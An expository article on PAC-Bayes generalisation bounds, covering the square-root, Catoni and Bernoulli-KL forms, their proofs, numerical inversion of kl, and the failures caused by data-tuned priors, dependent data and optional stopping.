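# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds: the square-root and Bernoulli-KL forms, and certificates valid at every sample size

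## Randomised predictors, priors, posteriors and risk certificates

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule learned from examples performs on new ones. Given a sample of data and a predictor learned from it, the bound gives an upper limit on the predictor's error rate on new data that holds with a probability the user sets beforehand. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over predictors, a prior and a posterior, named after those in Bayesian statistics. The first PAC-Bayes bounds date from the late 1990s, and interest in them rose sharply after 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained informative ones for neural networks.

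### Why training error is not a certificate

A PAC-Bayes bound gives a risk certificate, which is an upper bound on the predictor's true risk that is computed from the data and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The true risk is the expected loss on new data, and δ is the failure probability, often 0.05. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, gives the typical example of a predictor whose risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99.

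The sample consists of n independent draws Z₁, …, Zₙ from an unknown distribution D. A hypothesis h is a single rule for making predictions, such as a neural network with particular weights. Its loss on an example, ℓ(h, Z), lies between 0 and 1; in classification it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The true risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new draw from D, and the empirical risk R̂_n(h) is the average loss on the sample. If h was trained on that sample, the empirical risk is its training error.

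For a hypothesis that somebody fixed before seeing the sample, the step from R̂_n(h) to R(h) is easy. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂_n(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The n losses are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean R(h). Hoeffding showed that for such variables the expected value of exp(tn(R(h) − R̂_n(h))) is at most exp(nt²/8) for every t > 0. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a times its mean with probability at most 1/a), the probability that R(h) − R̂_n(h) exceeds s is then at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). Choosing t = 4s minimises this bound, giving exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives the margin in the formula. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.0122, so a hypothesis that errs on 5% of the sample has a certificate of about 6.2%.

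The same calculation fails badly when the data are used to choose the hypothesis. Suppose that the labels are fair coin flips with no connection to the inputs, so that every hypothesis has a true risk of exactly 0.5. Take 1,000 hypotheses, each of which assigns labels at random in its own way, and test them all on the same 100 examples. The best of them will typically get only about 34 wrong. Hoeffding's margin for n = 100 is 0.122, so an analyst who ignored the selection would certify a risk of at most 0.46 for a hypothesis whose true risk is 0.5. Any hypothesis with 37 or fewer mistakes produces a false certificate. One hypothesis fixed in advance has a 0.6% chance of doing so, well within the permitted 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is above 99%.

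If the set of hypotheses is finite, the bound can be repaired by giving each of the M hypotheses a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that any of the M inequalities fails is then at most δ, and the margin becomes √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ). This argument, the union bound, covers the selected hypothesis because it covers all M. In the coin-flip example, the margin rises to 0.223 and the certificate to about 0.56, which is valid but not very informative. In a more useful example from Alquier, the best of 100 classifiers has an error of 0.26 on 1,000 examples, and the certificate is 0.322.

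Counting hypotheses gives bounds too loose to be useful for neural networks, however. Alquier also considers a small network with 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and weights that are all either +1 or −1, which allows 2^1,000,100 different networks. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the union-bound margin is about 5.9, which is useless because the risk cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently by mistake, but that is also above 1.) With real-valued weights, the number of possible networks is infinite.

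### Priors, posteriors and the price of moving between them

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a distance between two distributions. Before looking at the data, the user fixes a distribution P over hypotheses, called the prior. After looking, the user chooses a distribution Q, called the posterior. The randomised predictor for Q, often called the Gibbs predictor, draws a fresh hypothesis from Q for each prediction. Its true risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over hypotheses h drawn from Q, and its empirical risk R̂_n(Q) is the same average of R̂_n(h).

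The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ),

with densities in place of probabilities where the hypotheses form a continuum. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q gives weight to hypotheses that P rules out.

Let P give equal weight 1/M to each of M hypotheses. If Q puts all its weight on one of them, the average that defines KL(Q‖P) has a single term, ln(1 / (1/M)) = ln M, which is exactly the term that appears in the union bound. If Q is spread evenly over 100 of the M hypotheses, the divergence is smaller, ln(M/100). *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) describes this as an advantage even for countable classes, because when a great many hypotheses fit the data about equally well, as can happen with mixtures of decision trees, a posterior that covers them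 all has a better guarantee than any one of them alone.

For the continuous case, let the hypotheses be vectors of weights, let P be a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance σ² in every direction, and let Q be the same Gaussian moved to a centre m. The normalising constants cancel, and the logarithm of the density ratio at a weight vector w is (‖w‖² − ‖w − m‖²) / (2σ²), or (2w·m − ‖m‖²) / (2σ²). Under Q the average of w is m, so

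KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖² / (2σ²).

The divergence depends only on how far the centre has moved in units of σ, not on the number of weights. The running example uses a divergence of 200, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. This divergence corresponds to moving the centre by 20σ or, in the finite case, to picking one hypothesis out of roughly 10^87.

The divergence does depend on the number of weights if the variances differ. Shrinking the standard deviation of Q to σ/100 adds about 4.1 for every weight, or 4.1 million for a network with a million weights, so a posterior that specifies its weights precisely has a large divergence from the prior. Relabelling the hypotheses does not change the divergence, which, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes, stays the same under any invertible transformation applied to both prior and posterior.

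### The bound and the order of its quantifiers

In words, a PAC-Bayes bound runs as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every randomised predictor has a true risk no larger than its empirical risk plus a margin, and the margin grows with the divergence of the posterior from the prior and shrinks with the sample size. In symbols, Alquier states one such bound as follows, for any D, P, n and δ, with a margin that Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, also gives, under McAllester's name:

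Pr( for all Q: R(Q) ≤ R̂_n(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the running example the margin is √(208.3 / 20,000), or 0.102, compared with 0.012 for a hypothesis fixed in advance. The margin is larger because the predictor was learned from the sample.

The quantifier "for all Q" is inside the probability. For fixed P, n and δ, the inequality therefore holds for every Q at once, except on a set of samples with total probability at most δ, so the user can choose Q after seeing the sample. If "for all Q" were outside, the theorem would guarantee only that the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each Q chosen before seeing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality already gives this kind of guarantee, and the coin-flip example shows that it can fail when Q is chosen using the sample. The sample size n is also outside the probability, so the bound as stated may not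 hold if the user keeps collecting data until the certificate looks good.

A close relative of the bound shows how much a quantifier can cost. Olivier Catoni's bound has the margin

λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ,

where λ is a positive number that the user must fix along with P. For a divergence of 200 the best choice is λ ≈ 4,030, and the margin is 0.101, marginally better than 0.102. But suppose that training ends with a divergence of only 20. The margin with λ = 4,030 is then 0.056, whereas the right λ would have given 0.034. The user may not go back and change it, because λ stands outside the probability. Alquier describes the usual remedy, which is to fix a grid of values for λ in advance and pay for the choice among them with a union bound.

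Because the inequality holds simultaneously for all Q, it applies whatever method produces Q, whether Bayes' rule, gradient descent or a search for the Q with the smallest certificate. The user may also train twenty posteriors, compute the certificate of each and keep the best without loosening the bound, provided that all twenty use the same prior and the same sample. The names "prior" and "posterior" therefore mislead readers from Bayesian statistics. Guedj stresses that these are different objects from their Bayesian namesakes, and that the prior gives structure to the set of predictors and need not express any knowledge about them.

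McAllester's aim was to let a Bayesian put any domain knowledge into the prior and keep the guarantee whether or not that knowledge is true. A poor prior makes the divergence large and the certificate loose, but the certificate is still valid. The guarantee no longer applies if the prior is chosen using the sample on which the bound is computed, or if the data are not independent draws from D. The prior can be learned from other data, such as a part of the sample that the analyst sets aside and leaves out of the bound.

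### What the bound leaves open about a single predictor

The certificate applies to R(Q), an average over hypotheses, but few people want to deploy a predictor that draws new weights for every input. Drawing one hypothesis from Q and keeping it can give a much higher risk than R(Q). For example, R(Q) is 0.1 if the posterior puts probability 0.9 on perfect hypotheses and 0.1 on hypotheses that are always wrong, so a single draw has a one-in-ten chance of always being wrong. Replacing Q by a point mass does not help when the prior is continuous, because the divergence is then infinite.

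There are partial ways round this. In binary classification, the weighted majority vote predicts the label chosen by hypotheses with more than half of the weight under Q. It is wrong only where hypotheses with at least half of the weight are wrong, so its risk is at most 2R(Q). *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) credits the simplest inequality of this sort to John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor in 2002 and lists later refinements. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as the squared error is, the predictor that averages the outputs under Q has a risk of at most R(Q).

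Alquier also gives a bound for a single hypothesis h drawn from Q, which replaces the KL divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)), the quantity whose average over Q is the divergence. The probability in this bound is over both the sample and the draw, and the rule that turns data into Q must now be fixed in advance. A user can therefore no longer try twenty training methods and keep the best without applying a union bound.

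### Origins

*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) began this line of work. According to Shawe-Taylor's later summary in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, its bound depended on the dimension of the space and the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with the data. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) proved a bound for countable classes, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln M, and another for a hypothesis drawn from the prior restricted to some set of hypotheses. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the analysis to general posteriors.

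Later work on this form of the bound has mostly reduced the logarithmic terms. At n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 200, the 1999 bound gives a margin of 0.108. McAllester's 2003 version, whose proof Robert Schapire helped simplify, gives 0.103, and the current version gives 0.102.

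## How a bound for the prior becomes a bound for every posterior

*PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2009) proves in a few lines a theorem that has most PAC-Bayes bounds for losses between 0 and 1 as special cases, including McAllester's and Catoni's. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence* (Bégin, Germain and colleagues, 2016) rearranges the proof so that a reader can examine and replace each inequality separately.

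A hypothesis drawn from the prior P is independent of the data, so its empirical risk is usually close to its true risk, much as in Hoeffding's inequality. The proof extends this statement about P to every posterior Q, with a bound that loosens as KL(Q‖P) grows.

### Measuring the gap

Before seeing the data, the user must pick a convex function Δ(r̂, r) that measures how far an empirical risk r̂ lies from a true risk r. Convex means that the function's value at an average of points is never more than the average of its values at those points.

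Three ways of measuring the gap between the empirical risk r̂ and the true risk r matter most. The squared gap 2(r̂ − r)² gives the square-root form of the bound. The divergence kl(r̂‖r) between coin flips with success probabilities r̂ and r gives the Bernoulli-KL form. The linear gap λ(r − r̂)/n, with λ fixed in advance, gives Catoni's bound.

The theorem puts an upper limit on Δ(R̂_n(Q), R(Q)), and the certificate is the largest r for which Δ(R̂_n(Q), r) stays within that limit. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) shows that every convex Δ can be replaced by one that never decreases as r grows and gives a certificate at least as tight.

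### The change of measure

Write E_P and E_Q for averages over hypotheses drawn from P and Q, and let φ be any function that assigns a number to each hypothesis. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality, also called the change-of-measure inequality, is

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp φ(h)].

According to Alquier, the version for finitely many hypotheses was an exercise in Solomon Kullback's 1959 book, and Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved the general case in 1976.

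The proof for a finite set, which *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) sets out line by line, takes little more than the definition of the divergence. If Q gives weight to a hypothesis that P rules out, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, summing over the hypotheses with Q(h) > 0,

E_Q[φ(h)] − KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) · ln( P(h) exp φ(h) / Q(h) ).

The right-hand side is an average of logarithms. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality applies: the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. That average is

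Σ Q(h) · P(h) exp φ(h) / Q(h) = Σ P(h) exp φ(h),

where the factors Q(h) have cancelled. The sum runs over only those hypotheses to which Q gives weight, so it is at most E_P[exp φ(h)], which completes the proof.

For example, let P give weight ½ to each of two hypotheses, with φ = 0 for one and φ = 2 for the other. Then ln E_P[exp φ] is 1.434. A posterior concentrated on the second hypothesis has an average φ of 2 and a divergence of ln 2 = 0.693, and the difference, 1.307, is below 1.434. For a posterior with weights 0.119 and 0.881, the difference equals 1.434. In general, the two sides are equal when Q(h) is proportional to P(h) exp φ(h), so no smaller right-hand side would be valid for every Q.

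The proof of the theorem applies the inequality to φ(h) = nΔ(R̂_n(h), R(h)). This gives

n E_Q[Δ(R̂_n(h), R(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln X, where X = E_P[exp(nΔ(R̂_n(h), R(h)))].

The inequality holds deterministically, for every sample and every Q. We cannot compute X, because it involves the unknown true risks. But X depends only on the sample and the prior, not on Q, so we only need to show that X is rarely large.

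### The average over samples

Write E_S for the average over samples of size n. The mean of X is a double average, first over hypotheses and then over samples, and the proof reverses the order:

E_S E_P[exp(nΔ(R̂_n(h), R(h)))] = E_P E_S[exp(nΔ(R̂_n(h), R(h)))].

Tonelli's theorem permits the exchange because the exponential is never negative, but P must be the same distribution for every sample. On the right-hand side, the hypothesis stays fixed while the sample varies, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

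With a loss of 0 or 1, the number of mistakes that a fixed hypothesis makes on n independent examples has a binomial distribution. If its true risk is r, the inner average is therefore

Σ C(n,k) r^k (1 − r)^(n−k) exp(nΔ(k/n, r)), summed over k from 0 to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. For losses that take values between 0 and 1, Andreas Maurer showed in 2004 that replacing each loss by a coin flip with the same mean can only raise the average of a convex function. The reason is that a convex function on the interval from 0 to 1 lies on or below the straight line joining its values at the two ends, and the coin flip's average lies exactly on that line.

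The true risk r is still unknown, so Bégin and colleagues take the largest value of the sum over all r from 0 to 1. This value, I(n), depends only on Δ and n. The exponential moment is at most exp(λ²/(8n)) for the linear gap, by Hoeffding's inequality, and at most 2√n for kl.

### One use of Markov's inequality, and the theorem

X is non-negative and its mean is at most I(n), so by Markov's inequality it exceeds I(n)/δ with probability at most δ. For all other samples ln X is at most ln(1/δ) + ln I(n), and the change-of-measure inequality becomes

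n E_Q[Δ(R̂_n(h), R(h))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln I(n), for every Q.

The left-hand side still averages the gaps of individual hypotheses, whereas a certificate needs the gap between the averages R̂_n(Q) and R(Q). As Δ is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that the gap between the averages is no larger than the average gap. Dividing by n gives the theorem:

Pr( for all Q: Δ(R̂_n(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln I(n)] / n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

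With the linear gap, ln I(n) is at most λ²/(8n), and multiplying both sides of the inequality by n/λ reproduces Catoni's margin.

The factor n in the exponent is a convention. Any other positive number fixed in advance could be used, and would then replace n as the divisor in the theorem. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* notes that a different factor can tighten the bound when KL(Q‖P) and the logarithm of the moment differ greatly in size, though Bégin and colleagues found n close to optimal in their experiments.

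Those experiments measured how loose each step of the proof is. Bégin and colleagues drew their samples with replacement from the 8,124 examples of a standard mushroom dataset and treated the full dataset as the whole population, so that they knew the true risks exactly. They then trained weighted votes over three sets of classifiers: 440 one-question rules, 500 shallow decision trees and 500 deeper ones. Markov's inequality was loose for the weak classifiers but not for the strongest. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the related Rényi divergence tightened the change of measure for the weak classifiers, but most of that gain was lost at the Markov step and the final bounds were only slightly better. Taking the worst r did not loosen the bound when Δ was kl, because r cancels from the sum.

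### Why one event is enough

The union bound for M hypotheses allows for M bad events, one per hypothesis. The proof above has only one, that X exceeds I(n)/δ, and this event does not depend on Q. If it does not occur, the inequality holds for whatever posterior the user then chooses, because the change-of-measure inequality holds for every Q and adds nothing to the failure probability.

Alquier's version of the proof makes the same point in another way. Since the change-of-measure inequality becomes an equality for the best choice of Q,

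E_S[ exp( the largest value over Q of { n E_Q[Δ(R̂_n(h), R(h))] − KL(Q‖P) } ) ] = E_S[X].

The worst posterior for each sample is already inside the average, so one use of Markov's inequality deals with all of them.

If the set of hypotheses is countable, X is a sum of non-negative terms P(h) exp(nΔ(R̂_n(h), R(h))), so it exceeds I(n)/δ whenever one term does. The term for h exceeds I(n)/δ when nΔ(R̂_n(h), R(h)) exceeds ln(1/P(h)) + ln(I(n)/δ). The single event X > I(n)/δ therefore occurs if any hypothesis exceeds its threshold. That threshold depends on the hypothesis's prior weight, as if a union bound had assigned it the share δP(h) of the failure probability.

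A direct union bound with those shares is slightly better for single hypotheses. Foong and colleagues note that when Δ is kl, the union bound gives the same inequality without the term ln(2√n)/n. At n = 10,000, this removes 5.3 from a numerator of 208.3 in the running example. But the PAC-Bayes theorem covers every distribution over the hypotheses, including continuous ones, to which a union bound does not apply. Alquier cites a tutorial in which Tim van Erven calls PAC-Bayes "a continuous union bound".

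### Where the assumptions enter

The proof uses the independence of the examples only when it averages over samples for a fixed hypothesis, where independence makes the number of mistakes binomial. Suppose a faulty program records one example 10,000 times. A hypothesis with a true risk of 0.5 then has an empirical risk of 0 half of the time. If the posterior equals the prior, the square-root margin is 0.020, so half of the time the user would certify a risk of 2% for a hypothesis whose true risk is 50%. For these data the exponential moment of the squared gap is exp(n/2), not 2√n, and using the correct value in the theorem raises the certificate above 0.5. The same proof structure therefore works for dependent data, as Alquier notes, provided one can bound the moment.

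The bound on the moment also requires a bounded loss. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. The true risk is 1, but with probability 0.99 a sample of 10,000 contains only zero losses, and the user would again certify 0.020. If losses are at most 1, an event too rare to appear in the sample adds no more than its own probability to the risk. For unbounded losses the moment can be infinite, and the theorem then gives no certificate.

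The Markov step fails if Δ is chosen after seeing the data, because I(n) bounds the mean of X for one fixed Δ. For the same reason, λ in Catoni's bound cannot be adjusted after seeing the data. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) report this mistake in two published extensions of McAllester's bound, one by Benjamin Guedj and Louis Pujol and the other by Fredrik Hellström and Giuseppe Durisi. Both optimised λ on the data without a union bound. Hellström and Durisi later corrected theirs by another method.

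The sample size n appears in the exponent, in I(n) and in the event to which Markov's inequality applies. For each n, the theorem excludes a set of samples with probability at most δ, but these sets vary with n, and their union can have probability 1. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) point out in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* that a bound for a fixed sample size is invalid if the data determine when to compute it.

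This failure can occur with probability 1, even for a single untrained hypothesis. Suppose its true risk is 0.5, the posterior equals the prior, and we use the linear gap with the best λ for each n, so that the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). By the law of the iterated logarithm, a user who keeps collecting data until the certificate falls below 0.5 will succeed with probability 1, though it may take a very long time. One remedy is to replace Markov's inequality with Ville's, which covers a whole sequence of sample sizes at once.

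### A prior tuned on the same data

The prior's independence from the data enters at the exchange of averages, and two hypotheses are enough to show what happens without it. Let each label be a fair coin toss. One hypothesis always predicts heads and the other always predicts tails, so both have a true risk of 0.5. Take n = 5, δ = 0.05 and the gap

Δ(r̂, r) = −ln(1 − r(1 − e^(−3))) − 3r̂,

which belongs to a family that Catoni introduced in 2007. Germain and colleagues calculate that with a loss of 0 or 1 its exponential moment is exactly 1 for any fixed hypothesis, so ln I(n) = 0. In this example exp(5Δ) is 25.1 for a hypothesis that makes no mistakes, 1.25 for one mistake and 0.06 for two.

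An honest user gives each hypothesis a prior weight of ½ before seeing the tosses, then puts all the posterior weight on the one with fewer mistakes. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is ln 2. If all five tosses agree, the chosen hypothesis makes no mistakes and the certificate is 0.549, which is valid.

A second user waits for the tosses and then declares a prior with all its weight on the better hypothesis. The posterior equals this prior, so the divergence is 0, and if all five tosses agree, the certificate is 0.474, which is false. Five tosses agree with probability 2/32, or 6.25%, so the certificate fails more often than the permitted 5%.

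With the second user's prior, the average of X over samples is

25.1 × 2/32 + 1.25 × 10/32 + 0.06 × 20/32 ≈ 2.00,

although the average of exp(5Δ) is 1 for each hypothesis separately. The prior has moved in every sample to the hypothesis with the larger exponential. There is then no fixed P to take outside the average over samples, and the exchange is invalid. Markov's inequality now allows the false certificate a probability of up to 2δ, and the missing ln 2 is exactly the divergence that the honest user paid.

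With M hypotheses, tuning the prior can increase the mean of X by a factor of up to M, because the largest of M exponentials is at most their sum. The exchange remains valid if the user learns the prior from examples that are not used to compute R̂_n, because the prior then stays fixed while the remaining examples vary.

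## The Bernoulli-KL form and how it is inverted

For losses between 0 and 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli distributions is the gap function that usually gives the tightest certificates. Its exponential moment has an exact formula that does not involve the unknown true risk. But the user must compute the certificate numerically, which takes a few lines of code.

### The divergence between two coin flips

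Let one coin come up heads with probability p and another with probability q. The divergence of the first from the second is

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. This is the divergence KL(Q‖P) of the earlier sections for distributions with only two outcomes. In a PAC-Bayes bound, p is the empirical risk and q is a candidate value for the true risk. The order matters: kl(0.05‖0.15) is 0.051, but kl(0.15‖0.05) is 0.070.

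With p fixed, the derivative of kl(p‖q) with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The divergence therefore falls to zero at q = p and rises after that, and it is convex in q. If p < 1, it grows without limit as q approaches 1, because a true risk of 1 would rule out any correct predictions.

Near q = p the divergence is roughly (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), the squared gap divided by twice the variance of a coin flip with probability p. A gap of 0.1 therefore gives a much larger divergence when p is small, with kl(0‖0.1) = 0.105 and kl(0.05‖0.15) = 0.051, but only kl(0.5‖0.6) = 0.020. If the true risk were 0.1, a sample of 100 examples with no mistakes would be very surprising, whereas 50 mistakes out of 100 would be only moderately surprising at a true risk of 0.6. The square-root form uses the squared gap, which ignores this difference and, by Pinsker's inequality, is never larger than kl.

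### The exponential moment

Take a loss of 0 or 1 and a fixed hypothesis with true risk r. If it makes k mistakes on n examples, its empirical risk is k/n, and the definition of kl gives

exp(n kl(k/n‖r)) = (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / ( r^k (1 − r)^(n−k) ).

Multiplying this by the binomial probability of k mistakes, C(n,k) r^k (1 − r)^(n−k), cancels every factor that contains r. The exponential moment is therefore the same for all hypotheses whose true risk is strictly between 0 and 1:

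ξ(n) = Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n.

Each term is the probability that a coin with heads probability k/n shows exactly k heads in n tosses. For n = 2 the sum is 1 + ½ + 1 = 2.5. None of the n + 1 terms exceeds 1, so ξ(n) is at most n + 1. Only the terms for k = 0 and k = n equal 1, and the middle terms are small when n is large. For n = 10,000, the term for k = 5,000 is the probability that a fair coin shows exactly 5,000 heads, which is 0.008. For large n the sum is therefore far smaller than n + 1.

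Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), worked out how much smaller. Stirling's formula, k! ≈ √(2πk) (k/e)^k, turns each term other than the first and last into

√( n / (2πk(n − k)) ).

The sum of 1/√(k(n − k)) for k from 1 to n − 1 approximates the area under the curve 1/√(t(1 − t)) between 0 and 1, which is π. The middle terms therefore add up to about √(n/(2π)) · π = √(πn/2).

To turn the approximation into a bound, Maurer used the error terms in Stirling's formula and showed that the sum of 1/√(k(n − k)) never exceeds π. With the two end terms included, the result is

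ξ(n) ≤ e^(1/(12n)) √(πn/2) + 2.

The right-hand side is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8, and Maurer also proved that ξ(n) is at least √n for n ≥ 2. Foong and colleagues point out that a numerical check confirms the upper bound for n from 1 to 7, so 2√n is valid for every sample size. At n = 10,000, the exact sum is 126.0, the approximation √(πn/2) gives 125.3, and the lower and upper bounds are 100 and 200. Using 200 instead of 126 adds 0.46 to a numerator of about 208.

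Maurer's coin-flip argument from the previous section extends this to losses between 0 and 1, such as the probability a classifier gives to the wrong labels. The function exp(n kl(average loss‖r)) is convex in the list of losses, because the average is linear, kl is convex, and the exponential is convex and increasing. We can therefore replace the losses with coin flips one at a time without lowering the moment. After n replacements, all the losses are coin flips and the moment is ξ(n).

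The inequality can be loose. If a hypothesis has a loss of exactly 0.3 on every example, its empirical and true risks are equal and its exponential moment is 1, not 126. The bound is still valid for such a hypothesis, but the constant losses do not make it tighter.

### The bound and its history

With Δ = kl and I(n) ≤ 2√n, the general theorem becomes

Pr( for all Q: kl(R̂_n(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

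The right-hand side of the inequality is the complexity term, written B below. In the running example it is 208.3/10,000, or 0.02083.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the first version in 2001, with a factor of order n in place of 2√n. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, gave a much simpler proof with the factor n + 1. A later proof by Langford shows directly how n + 1 can arise. It replaces exp(n kl) with one divided by the probability of the observed number of mistakes. The average of this quantity is the sum of Pr(k) · 1/Pr(k) over k from 0 to n, which has n + 1 terms, each equal to 1.

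Maurer's change from order n to 2√n has little effect on the certificate. In the running example with an empirical risk of 0.05, the certificate is 0.1078 with n + 1 and 0.1071 with 2√n. Maurer preferred to describe the gain as a smaller failure probability. At n = 10,000, if the older formula with ln(2n) guarantees a certificate with a failure probability of 1 in 100, the new formula guarantees the same certificate with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000.

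### Finding the certificate

The theorem limits the divergence between the two risks, but the user wants a limit on R(Q). Since kl(R̂_n(Q)‖q) increases with q once q is above the empirical risk, the certificate is the largest q for which

kl(R̂_n(Q)‖q) ≤ B.

Authors write this value as kl⁻¹(R̂_n(Q), B). The step loses nothing: above the empirical risk, a value of R(Q) satisfies the original inequality exactly when it is no larger than the certificate. As García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, note, nobody knows a general formula for the inverse, but it is easy to approximate. Bisection does so as follows:

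1. Set low to the empirical risk and high to 1.
2. Compute kl(R̂_n(Q)‖mid), where mid is the midpoint of low and high.
3. If the result is greater than B, set high to mid. Otherwise set low to mid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until low and high are as close as desired, then report high.

The first eight rounds for an empirical risk of 0.05 and B = 0.02083 run as follows.

| Round | low | high | mid | kl(0.05‖mid) | Change |
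|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 1.0000 | 0.5250 | 0.5409 | high falls |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0.5250 | 0.2875 | 0.1858 | high falls |
| 3 | 0.0500 | 0.2875 | 0.1688 | 0.0660 | high falls |
| 4 | 0.0500 | 0.1688 | 0.1094 | 0.0222 | high falls |
| 5 | 0.0500 | 0.1094 | 0.0797 | 0.0069 | low rises |
| 6 | 0.0797 | 0.1094 | 0.0945 | 0.0138 | low rises |
| 7 | 0.0945 | 0.1094 | 0.1020 | 0.0178 | low rises |
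| 8 | 0.1020 | 0.1094 | 0.1057 | 0.0199 | low rises |

The certificate now lies between 0.1057 and 0.1094. After 20 rounds the interval is less than a millionth wide, and the answer is 0.10715. A user who stops early still has a valid certificate if they report high rather than the midpoint.

Seeger recommended Newton's method, which needs fewer rounds. It replaces the curve by its tangent at the current guess and moves to the point where the tangent reaches B. If the first guess is 0.152, the certificate from the square-root form, the next three are 0.1122, 0.1073 and 0.1071. The curve is convex, so it never falls below its tangents. Each new guess is therefore at or above the exact answer and, apart from rounding, is a valid certificate.

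In a few cases there is a closed form. If the empirical risk is 0, then kl(0‖q) = −ln(1 − q), and the certificate is

1 − e^(−B).

In the running example this is 0.0206, slightly less than B itself. If the empirical risk is ½, then kl(½‖q) = −½ ln(4q(1 − q)), and solving the quadratic equation for q gives

½ (1 + √(1 − e^(−2B))),

or 0.601. The same complexity term thus adds 0.021 to an empirical risk of 0, 0.057 to one of 0.05 and 0.101 to one of 0.5.

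### A lower limit from the same inequality

The divergence also rises as q moves below the empirical risk, so the smallest q with kl(R̂_n(Q)‖q) ≤ B is a lower limit on the true risk. In the running example, with an empirical risk of 0.05, this limit is 0.0173. The true risk lies between 0.0173 and 0.1071 with probability at least 0.95. Both limits follow from one inequality, so δ does not need to be divided between them. The interval extends further above the empirical risk than below it because, near 0, a small change in the true risk greatly changes the probability of the sample.

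The lower limit is useful for comparing posteriors. If two posteriors use the same prior and sample, and the lower limit of one is above the certificate of the other, the user can conclude that the second has the smaller true risk. This does not increase δ, because the theorem covers every Q at once. If the empirical risk is 0, the lower limit is also 0.

### Catoni's 2007 bound for every parameter at once

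The example of five coin tosses in the previous section used one member of a family of gap functions,

C_β(p, q) = −ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−β))) − βp, for β > 0.

Since ln I(n) is 0 for every member, solving the general theorem for the true risk gives Catoni's 2007 bound:

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −βR̂_n(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−β)).

It is at least as tight as the bound from the linear gap with λ = nβ, but the user must again fix β before seeing the data. For an empirical risk of 0.05 in the running example, β = 0.824 gives a certificate of 0.1063, slightly tighter than the Bernoulli-KL form. With β = 3 the certificate is 0.165, and with β = 0.1 it is 0.263.

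The Bernoulli-KL form removes the need to guess, because kl(p‖q) is the largest value that C_β(p, q) takes over all β. To see this for p < q, set the derivative of C_β with respect to β to zero. This gives e^(−β) = p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)), or

β* = ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ),

the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of an error at risk q and at risk p. At this value, 1 − q(1 − e^(−β)) simplifies to (1 − q)/(1 − p), and C_β becomes

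ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) − p ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ) = kl(p‖q).

If p = 0, no finite β is best, but C_β approaches kl as β grows. Each C_β is convex and the supremum of a set of convex functions is convex, so the identity also shows that kl is jointly convex in p and q. The Jensen step of the proof requires this convexity.

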